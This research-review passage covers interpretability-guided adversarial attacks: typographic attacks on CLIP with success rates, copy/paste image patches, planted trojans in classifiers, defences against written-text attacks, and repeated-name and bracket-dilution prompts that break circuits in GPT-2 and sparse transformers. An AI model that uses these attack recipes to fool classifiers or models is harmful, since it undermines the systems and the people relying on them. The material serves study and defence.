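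Mu and Andreas then used the weights to design misleading images. One unit that responds to water that isn't blue strongly supports the label "swimming hole". Making the water blue, which should reduce the unit's activity, changed the label to "grotto". Another unit supports "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into an image of a corridor changed the label from "corridor" to "clean room". When they varied the size and position of the pasted images, the igloo example was quite reliable, but one that changed the label from "street" to "fire escape" was less so. They presented individual cases without an overall success rate or a comparison with randomly chosen objects, so the results show that such images exist but not how often a description leads to one.

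Mu and Andreas also tried the altered images on three other networks trained on the same photographs. Blue water produced "grotto" in many of the models, but the igloo alteration didn't work across models. An attack that transfers is weaker evidence about a particular unit, although security researchers usually find it more impressive. The other networks don't contain that unit, so their shared mistake suggests a bias in the training photographs that several networks learned, perhaps in different ways. Mu and Andreas interpret the blue-water result as a sign of such a bias and the igloo result as a quirk of one model.

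To test whether a unit is responsible for an attack's success, a researcher can measure whether the pasted object activates the unit, then hold the unit at its activity on the original image and see whether the right label returns. If the wrong label remains, other parts of the network are enough to produce it, and the attack gives little support to the claim that the unit was responsible. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their descriptions as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

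### Written words that mislead CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, allowed a much simpler kind of attack. It has an image network and a text network, trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. To classify a photograph, CLIP can compare the photograph's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choose the closest. Because many images on the internet contain writing, the image network also learned to respond to written words.

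Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One neuron responds to Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". OpenAI's announcement of the research, *multimodal neurons*, describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. One would therefore predict that writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog would make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and it did.

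To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues wrote a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in the same positions and font each time. They counted an attack as successful when the model ranked the intended label first, and excluded photographs that already had that label. They found some of the words by looking at neurons and others by a brute-force search through the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked.

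| Text on the image | Intended label | How they found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Looking at neurons | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Searching class names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Looking at neurons | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Looking at neurons | 36.4% |

The search also found "pizza", "rifle", "radio", "iPod" and "library". An attacker therefore only needed to know that CLIP responds to writing, and didn't have to describe any neuron. The project's history supports this. According to its list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed these attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images.

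The more specific contribution of the neuron descriptions was words that are not class names. But "trash" for a waste container and "meow" for a cat are also easy to guess from their meaning. The dollar signs are the least obvious choice, and they had the lowest success rate. A description of a single neuron can also be too little to predict the outcome. The neuron behind "trash" responds to necklaces as well as waste containers, so its activity alone doesn't determine which label the model should output.

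These results strongly support the claim that written words can override the rest of a picture in CLIP. They are weaker evidence for the role of any one neuron, because a network that spread its response to "trash" over hundreds of neurons could make the same mistakes.

Ordinary pixel optimisation remains a more flexible attack than adding text. Fort's *Pixels still beat text* showed that a sticker with the word "bird" makes CLIP label a dog as a bird, and that a small change to the pixels then makes it answer "frog". Putting the sticker on an actual bird made the image easier to classify but did not make it more resistant to pixel changes. From knowing that CLIP responds to words, we can therefore predict the mistake caused by the sticker but not the one caused by the pixel changes.

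### Testing whether the neuron descriptions helped

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) generated images from descriptions of neurons, then repeated the procedure without the relevant descriptions. Most of the earlier work lacked this comparison.

Gandelsman and colleagues studied a version of CLIP whose image network is a transformer. A neuron in this network has almost no direct effect on the output, and disabling neurons isn't very informative because others compensate, much as the backup heads do in GPT-2's name circuit. They therefore measured what a neuron contributes through the attention heads in later layers, which they call its second-order effect. Mean-ablating these effects for all the neurons in layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, while mean-ablating the neurons' activity itself left it at 52.3%.

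They found that each neuron had a significant effect on less than 2% of images, and that this effect pointed in roughly one direction. CLIP puts images and text in the same vector space, so they could approximate that direction by a weighted sum of word vectors, which gives a list of weighted words for each neuron. One neuron's list included both "yacht" and "cabriolet", an open-topped car. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic. Such a neuron can be used to confuse a classifier, because a picture related to one of its meanings may add to the score of another.

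Suppose the aim is to make CLIP label a picture of a ship as a truck. Let v be the vector for "truck" minus the vector for "ship". For the 100 neurons most closely aligned with v, the method scores each word j:

score(j) = Σ γ(j, n) · ⟨v, r(n)⟩

Here r(n) is the direction of neuron n, γ(j, n) is the weight of word j in that neuron's list, and the term in angle brackets measures how far the neuron pushes from "ship" towards "truck". If a word has weights of 0.5 and 0.2 in two neurons, and those neurons push by 0.4 and −0.1, its score is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18. A language model wrote scene descriptions that combined a ship with high-scoring words, leaving out anything related to trucks. An image generator then turned the descriptions into pictures.

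Gandelsman and colleagues ran this three times for each pair of labels. The table gives the average number of images, out of 100, that fooled CLIP when it had to choose between the two labels. "Similar words" are the words whose vectors are closest to v, chosen without using neurons. The "indirect effects" column uses descriptions based on what changes when a neuron is disabled.

| True object and intended label | Second-order effects | Indirect effects | Similar words | Random neurons |
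|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse as automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog as deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird as frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship as truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship as automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The second-order descriptions did best on every pair. Their advantage is clear for dogs and deer and for ships and trucks, but uncertain for birds and frogs, where the standard deviations were 4.5 for the second-order method and 2.9 for similar words. The random-neuron images are a good control because they went through the same language model and image generator.

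Most of the predictions still failed. Even for dogs and deer, more than three-quarters of the images didn't fool CLIP. Some failures may come from the image generator, which can leave out an important object. Gandelsman and colleagues also suggest that neurons interact, so a neuron that pushes towards "dog" may stay inactive when another pushes towards "frog". Their word lists would miss these interactions because they treat each neuron separately.

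The researchers removed by hand any images that showed the target object or lacked the true one. Some filter is necessary, since CLIP isn't wrong to label a picture "truck" if it contains a truck. To avoid bias, however, the person filtering should not know which method produced an image or how CLIP classified it. The researchers also mapped which parts of some misclassified images contributed to the wrong label. The added objects contributed most, so in those cases the mistake did come from the content that the descriptions had suggested.

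### Finding the same images by search

Another approach starts with an attack and develops a description afterwards. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used an image generator to produce patches that push a classifier towards a chosen label. They adjusted the generator's internal activity instead of individual pixels, so the patches tended to contain recognisable shapes. They optimised each patch over many photographs and positions, and penalised fine, noisy textures.

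Generated patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. The researchers guessed that a traffic light might have the same effect and pasted a photograph of one beside a bee. The classifier's output changed from "bee" at 55% confidence to "fly" at 97%. The photograph is important to the test because a generated patch might work through a hidden pattern that people can't see, and an ordinary photograph is unlikely to contain the same pattern.

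Casper and colleagues tried only four combinations of classes, and their later paper describes one of them, making traffic lights look like flies, as unsuccessful. For most of the attacks, they allowed themselves up to ten natural patches, and they displayed the 6 photographs out of 50 on which confidence in the target label rose most. As with the best of twenty attacks, having several attempts makes a chance success more likely.

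Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the whole search for copy/paste attacks in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. For each attack, they generated ten artificial patches and compared them with 265,457 natural images, using the classifier's activity just before the output. They took the 300 closest matches, excluding any image for which the classifier ranked the target label in its top ten. They tested all 300 on 50 photographs and kept the ten that most increased the classifier's confidence in the target label.

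Without human guidance, the method found working patches for all nine ImageNet copy-and-paste attacks that Casper and colleagues knew of, including three by Carter and colleagues. In most cases it found objects similar to those in the earlier work, along with some new ones. It uses the network's internal activity to measure similarity, but nobody has to say what any unit detects, so a verbal description isn't necessary for finding such images, although it was one way to find them.

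In the larger search, Casper and colleagues attacked 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. In all but one pair, at least one of the ten selected patches fooled the classifier on at least one photograph. A single changed label between similar classes is therefore weak evidence. Of the 50,000 selected patches, 6.9% worked on at least half of the photographs, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from the centre of target-class images and selected at the same rate.

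The two figures differ partly because the search excluded patches that resembled the target class. But the comparison suggests that pasting in a piece of the target is at least as effective as pasting in a surprising object. An object like the baseball is interesting because it doesn't look like the target to a person, so an attack's success rate is a poor measure of how much the attack reveals about the network.

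Attacks between dissimilar classes were much harder. Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related classes, such as fire engines and street signs. Only 1 of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs, but the artificial patches usually did. The network's most exploitable patterns apparently have no close match among ordinary photographs, though the search may have missed one.

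### Planted flaws with a known answer

With a naturally trained network, nobody knows the correct description in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting 12 trojans in a classifier. A trojan is a trained association between a trigger and a wrong label. The triggers included pasted images such as a smiley emoji, visual styles such as wood grain, and natural objects. For example, the researchers trained the classifier to label any photograph containing a fork as "cicada". They chose the wrong labels at random so that nobody could guess them from the meaning of the triggers.

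Nine tools then generated pictures of what might trigger each wrong label. For each tool, 100 people looked at its pictures and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine tools. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People using any single tool's pictures chose correctly no more than half the time on average, and no tool worked for the visual styles. The best results came from the generated patches of the 2021 study, a variant of them, and the automated search for natural images. People who saw the pictures from all nine tools did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

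Two of the tools resembled the first two steps of the neuron-based method. For each wrong label, they found the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most increased its score, then generated an image for each neuron. People learned less from these images than from images that maximised the label's own output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern spread over many neurons, and that looking at neurons one at a time introduces irrelevant features. The weaker result for neuron images is direct evidence against relying on separate neuron descriptions to predict failures, although the test did not cover the word lists that Gandelsman and colleagues used.

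The benchmark also shows how often to expect a correct description to succeed. The pasted triggers caused the intended mistake on 92% to 98% of test images, but forks produced "cicada" only 30.8% of the time, and the best natural object, a donut, succeeded 42.8% of the time. Most predictions based on the correct description "forks cause the label cicada" would therefore fail. So a success rate of 2 in 5, like the one Carter and colleagues reported, is compatible with a true description, as long as the description doesn't imply a higher rate.

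The task may have been easier than real debugging because trojans tend to be unusually strong associations and the participants had a list of possible answers. But they saw only pictures and couldn't run their own tests on the network, which may have made it harder. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that a follow-up competition produced better tools and a new record on the benchmark, but they conclude that it remains difficult to help people identify trojans reliably.

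### Defences as tests of the explanation

Since 2025, researchers have used explanations of CLIP to prevent attacks that add written words to an image. Unlike a misleading image, such a defence tests whether the explanation covers every route by which written words affect the output. If it does, removing the components it identifies should make the attacks fail while leaving ordinary recognition mostly intact.

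*Dyslexify* (2025) describes a defence based on locating information about written words in CLIP. It uses two simple classifiers trained on the activity at every layer, one to identify the object in the picture and the other the written word. In models of every size, information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers. Attention layers added this information, while feed-forward layers removed or obscured it, so the defence ablates a circuit made only of attention heads.

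Others have looked for the relevant parts with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a small number of active features. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats a feature's description as a hypothesis to be checked by changing the model's behaviour in a controlled experiment. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) measured how far CLIP's features can steer its output, and used them to defend against misleading words in images better than earlier methods did. Changing a feature directly gives better evidence about its effect than pasting an object into an image, which changes many features at once. But it doesn't show that the feature's description will predict which new photographs activate it.

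*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026) presents a defence and tests what its selected heads respond to. It reports that the heads rank in much the same order whether the test uses scrambled characters or real words, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.79. The heads therefore seem to respond to the appearance of printed script in general. Describing one of them as a detector of the word "trash" would be too narrow, even if disabling it stopped attacks that use that word.

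On the broader description, changing the word or the font should not get around the defence, because the text still looks like printed script. Handwriting, extreme distortion or very faint text might get around it, as might an attack that works through heads the defence leaves active. The evaluation didn't cover these cases or measure how much the defence impairs CLIP's ability to read signs and other legitimate text. Handwriting is an especially important omission, since Goh and colleagues began with handwritten labels on household objects, and OpenAI reported that photographs of handwritten text could often fool the model.

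## Prompts built to break the name-tracking circuit in GPT-2

If the three-step account of GPT-2 small's name task is right, the model should be unable to choose between the two names when both repeat. This prediction is more definite than those from most descriptions of image neurons. Wang and colleagues tested it in the paper that introduced the circuit, and other researchers have since extended the test and found gaps in the explanation.

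### Repeating the other name

Wang and colleagues added a short sentence about the indirect object to their usual templates, just before the subject hands something over. If John is about to give Mary a bottle of milk, the added sentence might be "Mary had a good day." They wrote five such sentences, all unrelated to the rest of the prompt. A human reader would still expect "Mary" at the end, since John wouldn't give the milk to himself.

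In the control prompts they repeated the subject's name instead, as in "John had a good day."

| Prompts | Average logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject (control) | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object (attack) | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The model did slightly better on the control prompts than on the usual ones, so adding a sentence does not by itself hurt performance. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one almost 60 times as often on the adversarial prompts as on the control prompts.

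The control doesn't rule out every other explanation. A model that preferred the less frequent name would behave in much the same way, because the attack mentions Mary and John twice each. Someone could think of that rule without looking inside the network. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found these prompts without the circuit, given enough effort. According to their companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, one of them thought about adversarial examples for an hour before finding these. The circuit therefore seems only to have made the search easier.

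A typo in the post also led to a small accidental replication. The example prompt repeated the wrong name, which made it a control prompt. A reader who ran it found that the model gave the wrong completion a probability of only 2.6%. When the reader repeated the other name instead, the probability rose to 8.1%. One of the researchers then corrected the typo.

Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the attack works inside the model. The S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the model away from the repeated name, normally attend mostly to the second mention of the subject. Under the attack they also attend to the second mention of the indirect object. This pattern never arises in the prompts they used to work out the circuit, so their analysis doesn't cover it.

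### A second and a third mention

In 2024, Nainani and colleagues extended the attack and measured both the isolated circuit and the full model. The indirect object appears twice in their DoubleIO prompts, as in the original attack, and three times in their TripleIO prompts. The subject appears twice in both.

The algorithm again gives no clear prediction for DoubleIO. Its prediction for TripleIO depends on how one interprets step two. Taken literally, that step still removes both names. But if it suppresses a name more strongly the more often the name recurs, the model should wrongly output John instead of Mary. The original control gave some reason to doubt the second interpretation, since a third mention of the subject widened the margin by only 0.09.

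| Prompts | Prediction from the algorithm | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | The right name | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | No clear answer | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | The wrong name, if suppression grows with repetition | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model's margin fell to 61% of its usual value with one extra mention and to 35% with two, but on average the right name still scored higher. The circuit's margin barely changed, and was even slightly larger on TripleIO prompts than on the usual ones, which is why the faithfulness ratio rose so far above 1.

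### S2 Hacking

The circuit's correct answers on prompts designed to defeat it may be weaker evidence of generality than they appear. Nainani and colleagues traced much of this success to the way experimenters isolate the circuit. They called the effect S2 Hacking, where "S2" is the label for the second mention of the subject.

The effect arises because the heads that detect repeats belong to the circuit only at S2. On a DoubleIO prompt about John and Mary, this has the following consequences:

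1. In the intact model, the repeat-detecting heads work at every position. They register a repeat at the second "Mary" as well as at the second "John".
2. The S-Inhibition Heads at the final word read both signals. They steer the Name Mover Heads away from both names, so Mary loses part of her usual advantage.
3. To isolate the circuit, the experimenter keeps the repeat-detecting heads at the second "John" and ablates them everywhere else, including at the second "Mary".
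4. The S-Inhibition Heads now receive a repeat signal only for John. They steer the Name Mover Heads away from John, and Mary wins by close to her usual margin.

By keeping only the path from S2, the experimenter effectively gives the circuit the answer, because choosing that path requires knowing which of the repeated names is the subject of the last clause. The model has to determine that from the prompt. On the usual prompts, keeping only this path does little harm because John is the only repeated name, so there is no competing signal to remove. The circuit can therefore get a good faithfulness score on those prompts despite the problem.

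When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits directly on the new prompts, they found the same heads with additional input connections. This supports the claim that these heads perform the task, and it suggests a fairer test in which the repeat-detecting heads stay active at both repeated names. But a circuit revised in this way has been fitted to DoubleIO prompts, so a good score on them would no longer be a successful prediction. Testing the revised circuit would require new prompts, such as sentences with three names, two of which repeat.

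### The right direction and the wrong size

The algorithm correctly predicted the direction of the effect. Repeating Mary's name lowered the margin, repeating it again lowered it further, and repeating John's name did not lower it. But the algorithm implied that the margin should fall to zero or below, and it fell by only 65% in the original attack, 39% for DoubleIO and 65% for TripleIO.

The 65% and 39% figures both come from adding one mention of the indirect object, so the size of the effect must also depend on something else that differed between the two experiments. This could be a factor the algorithm doesn't include, such as the wording of the prompts or the choice of names.

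The size matters because it determines how often the model makes a mistake. In the companion post, the researchers put the standard deviation of the logit difference at about 40% of its mean, or roughly 1.4. If the margins follow a bell curve with that spread, the average margin gives an approximate error rate:

| Average logit difference | Where it comes from | Approximate share of prompts with the wrong name ahead |
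|---|---|---|
| 3.55 | Usual prompts | 0.6% |
| 2.118 | DoubleIO | 7% |
| 1.23 | Original attack | 19% |
| 0 | The algorithm's prediction | 50% |

The first and third estimates are close to the 0.7% and 23.4% that Wang and colleagues measured, so the approximation is reasonable. Someone who took the algorithm literally would have expected twice as many errors as the original attack produced. Knowing only that the margin would fall wouldn't have been enough to predict whether the error rate would be 7% or 50%.

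Wang and colleagues did not state in advance how large the effect should be. If they had predicted that the margin would fall below a quarter of its usual value, the result would have counted against them, because 35% of the margin remained.

The size of the margin is hard to explain even on ordinary prompts. In a comment on the companion post, one of the researchers reported testing the circuit with causal scrubbing, which resamples all the activity that an explanation treats as interchangeable. With the feed-forward sublayers left free, the average logit difference was 1.854, about half the original. A stricter version, which also specified some of the routes through those sublayers, left 0.831, or 22%. The circuit had kept 87% under mean ablation, which made the explanation look considerably more complete than these tests did.

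### Is the circuit wrong, or only the summary?

These failures are clear evidence against the three-step algorithm, but it is less clear that they are evidence against the more detailed account of the heads, in which the S-Inhibition Heads send separate signals about where the repeated name first appears (the position signal) and which name it is (the token signal).

To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-Inhibition Heads with their output on altered prompts. Swapping the positions of the two names reversed the position signal. Using random names made the token signal irrelevant, and exchanging the names' roles reversed it. The resulting logit differences were:

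| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · token

Each signal is 1 when original and −1 when reversed, and the token signal is 0 when the name is unrelated. For instance, with the original position signal and a reversed token signal, the formula gives 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32, compared with a measured 1.77. The average error is about 7% of the usual margin.

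The formula was fitted to changes made inside the model, but one can extend it to the attack with an extra assumption. Suppose the signals from the two repeated names mix in proportion to the attention that the S-Inhibition Heads pay to each. If a fraction *a* goes to the second "John" and the rest to the second "Mary", both signals take the value 2*a* − 1, which gives

logit difference ≈ 3.30 · (2*a* − 1)

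Equal attention to the two repeats gives a margin of zero, as the algorithm predicts. The margin of 1.23 in the original attack would require 69% of this attention to go to John, and the DoubleIO margin of 2.118 would require 82%. The mixing rule is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by measuring the attention on each attack prompt and checking whether it predicts that prompt's margin.

The published explanation doesn't provide a value for *a*, and Wang and colleagues list the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition Heads among the things they do not understand. The head-level account therefore doesn't predict how large the attack's effect should be. The three-step summary does imply a size, but it is wrong because the summary describes a competition between signals of unequal strength as the complete removal of every repeated name.

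*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, moves towards predicting the size of an effect. It refits the position and token signals on its own prompts, then uses a linear function of the two to predict the logit difference when an experimenter changes either signal inside the model. It finds that methods can separate the signals. However, the function only allows each signal to match the prompt or be reversed, so it doesn't cover the mixture of signals that probably arises when both names repeat.

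It is also unclear what the position signal represents. Wang and colleagues expected it to represent mostly the distance between the two mentions of the subject. Consistent with this, the margin barely changed (3.57 instead of 3.56) when they took the heads' output from prompts with longer openings. That rules out a signal based on absolute position, but not other possibilities. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed that the signal indicates whether the repeated name first appeared after the word "and". A longer opening changes neither this nor the distance, so they instead replaced "and" with "alongside", which should disrupt a signal tied to "and" but leave the distance intact. The results favoured their interpretation.

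This also helps explain why Franco and colleagues' circuits separate by name order, since the order determines which name follows "and". An attack might therefore work better in one order than the other, and averaging over both would hide the difference. Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their circuits can't show whether this happens.

### New sentences, names and objects

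Some of the explanation does hold on unfamiliar prompts. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for small sets of directions in a model's activity that are responsible for the name task, in GPT-2 small and five other models. On 27 new sentence frames with 40 new names, reversing the activity along these directions inverted the answer in all six models, but reversing it along the single direction of greatest variation did not.

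Removing the relevant directions at the second mention of the subject reduced GPT-2 small's performance almost to chance on the prompts used to find those directions. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' claim that the model gets its decisive information from the repeated subject. The same removal affected the other five models less, so they may have other ways to find the answer, and an attack that interferes only with the repeat signal might do less damage to them.

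Unlike the algorithm, GPT-2 small doesn't treat all names alike. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran all of the roughly 9 million prompts that fit the original templates in one of the two name orders. The model preferred the wrong name on 1.348% of them, and the failures were concentrated on particular names. When Lisa was the subject and Katie the indirect object, the average margin was 0.018, compared with about 1.8 when Lisa was paired with other names.

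This search used no knowledge of the mechanism, yet it found a pair of names that reduces the margin more than the duplicate-name attack does. The comparison favours the search, which picked the worst of thousands of pairs, while Wang and colleagues reported an average over all their names. Still, it shows that unguided search is a strong alternative to attacks based on the mechanism for a task this small. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also searched among prompts, but for those on which the circuit and the model disagree most. Larger models make fewer errors on the original templates; ronakrm found errors on 0.044% of the prompts for GPT-2 medium and 0.064% for GPT-2 large.

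The object being handed over matters too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested 300 prompts with eight different objects. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the prompts with "the keys" and on 7.5% of the rest. These figures aren't comparable with the attack's 23.4%, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the right name as a failure. A model that continued "gave the keys to" with "the" would fail, even if it still ranked Mary above John. This stricter scoring probably also explains most of the gap between the 79.7% overall accuracy they measured and the 99% that Wang and colleagues reported.

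Zhang and colleagues found that the object in the prompt can change which of the two names the model ranks higher. The published circuit fails to reproduce most of the model's errors, so they searched for omitted heads that would help it reproduce more. They added 63 combinations of head and position, then tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The share of the model's errors that it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correctly answered prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reached at most 41.3%, so the circuit's larger size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

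Zhang and colleagues then examined the 137 errors that only the enlarged circuit reproduced. They replaced what the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with what those heads would have read if the object had been "snack". The circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the replacement but held the output of the S-Inhibition Heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Information about the object therefore affects the answer partly through the S-Inhibition Heads, which also suppress repeated names.

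They also identified a second omitted influence, from five heads in the first layer. These heads change how the model represents the correct name, which makes the Name Mover Heads less likely to retrieve it. Transferring only this change into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. An explanation that included both influences might predict the size of the duplicate-name effect better, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on ordinary prompts, where only the subject repeats.

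In the comments on the companion post, one of the original researchers had suggested that an object's meaning might interfere with the circuit. If Elizabeth gives away a bone, the researcher reasoned, "a dog" is a plausible recipient, while a kiss makes a person's name more likely. That would explain why the model sometimes avoids both names, but not why changing the object makes it prefer one person over the other. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine which property of the object matters, so their finding can't yet be used to predict which new objects will produce the wrong name.

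## Attacks read off circuits for brackets, line breaks and other tasks

The three-step algorithm for the name task implied the right direction for the effect of the repeated-name attack but the wrong size. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a circuit that determines how many brackets should close a list in Python code. Its central step is a plain average, so anyone who knows the circuit can work out roughly where it should fail.

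### Counting brackets by averaging

Circuits in ordinary language models are hard to describe completely, partly because each neuron has so many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task with everything else mean-ablated. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from equally capable dense models, in which nearly all weights are nonzero.

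Each task is a choice between two possible next tokens. In the bracket task, a flat list such as "[3, 8, 5" should end with "]", while the last row of a nested list such as "[[3, 8], [5, 1" should end with "]]". Gao and colleagues found that the model chooses in three steps:

1. **Detect.** One channel of an attention head in layer 2 is active at every opening bracket.
2. **Average.** The head pays almost equal attention to every token so far, so its output is the average of that channel over the whole text. It writes this average to a single channel of the residual stream, which serves as the model's estimate of nesting depth.
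3. **Apply a threshold.** A head in layer 4 compares the estimate with a fixed level. If the estimate is higher, the head raises the logit of "]]".

The third step relies on an attention sink, a learned score that competes with the tokens for a head's attention. The softmax makes this work almost like a switch. A single token would get about 2% of the attention if its score were 4 below the sink's, and about 98% if it were 4 above.

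Up to a constant factor, the depth estimate is therefore

depth estimate = opening brackets / tokens so far

This is not a true measure of depth, because the model divides by the length of the text and doesn't track which brackets are still open. The model can still separate flat lists from nested ones in texts of similar length, since a nested list contains more opening brackets.

### Two ways to fool the average

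The formula suggests two attacks. One adds an opening bracket unrelated to the list, for example in a comment, which Python ignores. The other makes a nested list so long that its brackets become a small share of the text. The numbers below are invented, with a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | Flat | Flat |
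| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | Nested | Nested |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | Flat | Nested |
| Flat list after a comment with one stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.167 | Nested | Flat |

The two attacks work against each other because a comment adds tokens as well as a bracket, so a long comment can dilute its own effect. At this threshold, one stray bracket fools the circuit only in texts of at most 13 tokens, since 2/13 is 0.154 and 2/14 is 0.143. Three stray brackets can fool it in texts of up to 26 tokens.

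Both attacks worked on the real model. Gao and colleagues used an adversarial comment to make it close a flat list with two brackets. Very long nested lists made it predict a single bracket, even when the researchers ran the complete model instead of the isolated circuit. The size of this second effect tracked the depth channel's activity exactly. That is better evidence than the wrong answer alone, because a model could fail on long lists for many reasons, most of which would not involve this channel.

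The comment attack is a single demonstration and needs a control. A comment of the same length without a bracket should leave the answer unchanged. A better test would use brackets that close properly. The description includes no step that subtracts closing brackets, so a complete nested list earlier in the file should raise the average just as a stray bracket does. If only unmatched brackets cause errors, some part of the model must be cancelling the matched ones, and the description is missing that step.

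A test of dilution needs to control for length. In a nested list with many short rows, every row adds another opening bracket, so if each row has five tokens, the average never falls much below 0.2, however long the list becomes. The circuit therefore implies that the model should fail on a list with a few long rows but not on an equally long list with many short ones. If the model handled long texts badly, it would fail on both.

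Gao and colleagues left seemingly redundant parts out of their description, including an attention layer that amplifies the depth estimate, and rescaled other parts to compensate. They also acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. The dilution attack still worked on the complete model, so the omitted parts did not correct this mistake. An incomplete explanation can therefore predict a failure, as long as the parts it omits do not correct that failure.

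A similar attack on another circuit from Gao and colleagues would probably fail. When the model has to close a string, one neuron detects the opening quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later head finds the opening mark and copies the sign. As described, this circuit implies that an earlier double-quoted string should interfere with closing a single-quoted one, because the head would find both opening marks and mix their signs. But when Gao and colleagues looked at ordinary code, the head's output was near zero outside strings, so something must cancel the signal once a string has closed. The published circuit has no such step, but they claim only that it describes how the model closes strings on their task prompts.

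### What it means that dense models failed too

Gao and colleagues found that dilution also fooled dense models of similar ability, and they conclude that the weakness is not peculiar to sparse models. This matters because weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than comparable dense ones, and their circuits are useful mainly as a guide to what ordinary models do.

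The transfer is still weak evidence that the dense models use the same circuit. The shared cause may be the training data, as with image attacks that transfer between classifiers. The models learned from the same kind of code, and if long nested lists were rare in it, different mechanisms could all have failed on them. Attention also makes averaging an easy way to estimate a count, so the dense models may average too, but with other components or a different threshold.

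Tests on the dense models could distinguish these possibilities. If the models average opening brackets, stray brackets should fool them as well, but lists with many short rows should not. Adding stray brackets to a diluted nested list should restore the right answer, because it raises the average again. If the models are instead generally weak on long lists, there is no reason to expect the stray brackets to help.

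Looking inside the dense models would give more direct evidence. Gao and colleagues developed a method for this. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which are learned maps that translate between its activity and a dense model's. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, whose probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change to the depth channel would test whether a dense model also represents nesting depth as an average.

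### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have lines of limited width. A language model continuing such text has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit, even though its input is tokens, not an image of the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

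In their main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

The model estimates how many characters the current line contains and how wide the earlier lines were. Attention heads compare the two to estimate how much room remains, and later layers compare that room with the length of the predicted next word. Gurnee and colleagues tested the character-count estimate by replacing the activity that represents 42 characters with the average activity for other counts, which changed whether the model predicted a newline.

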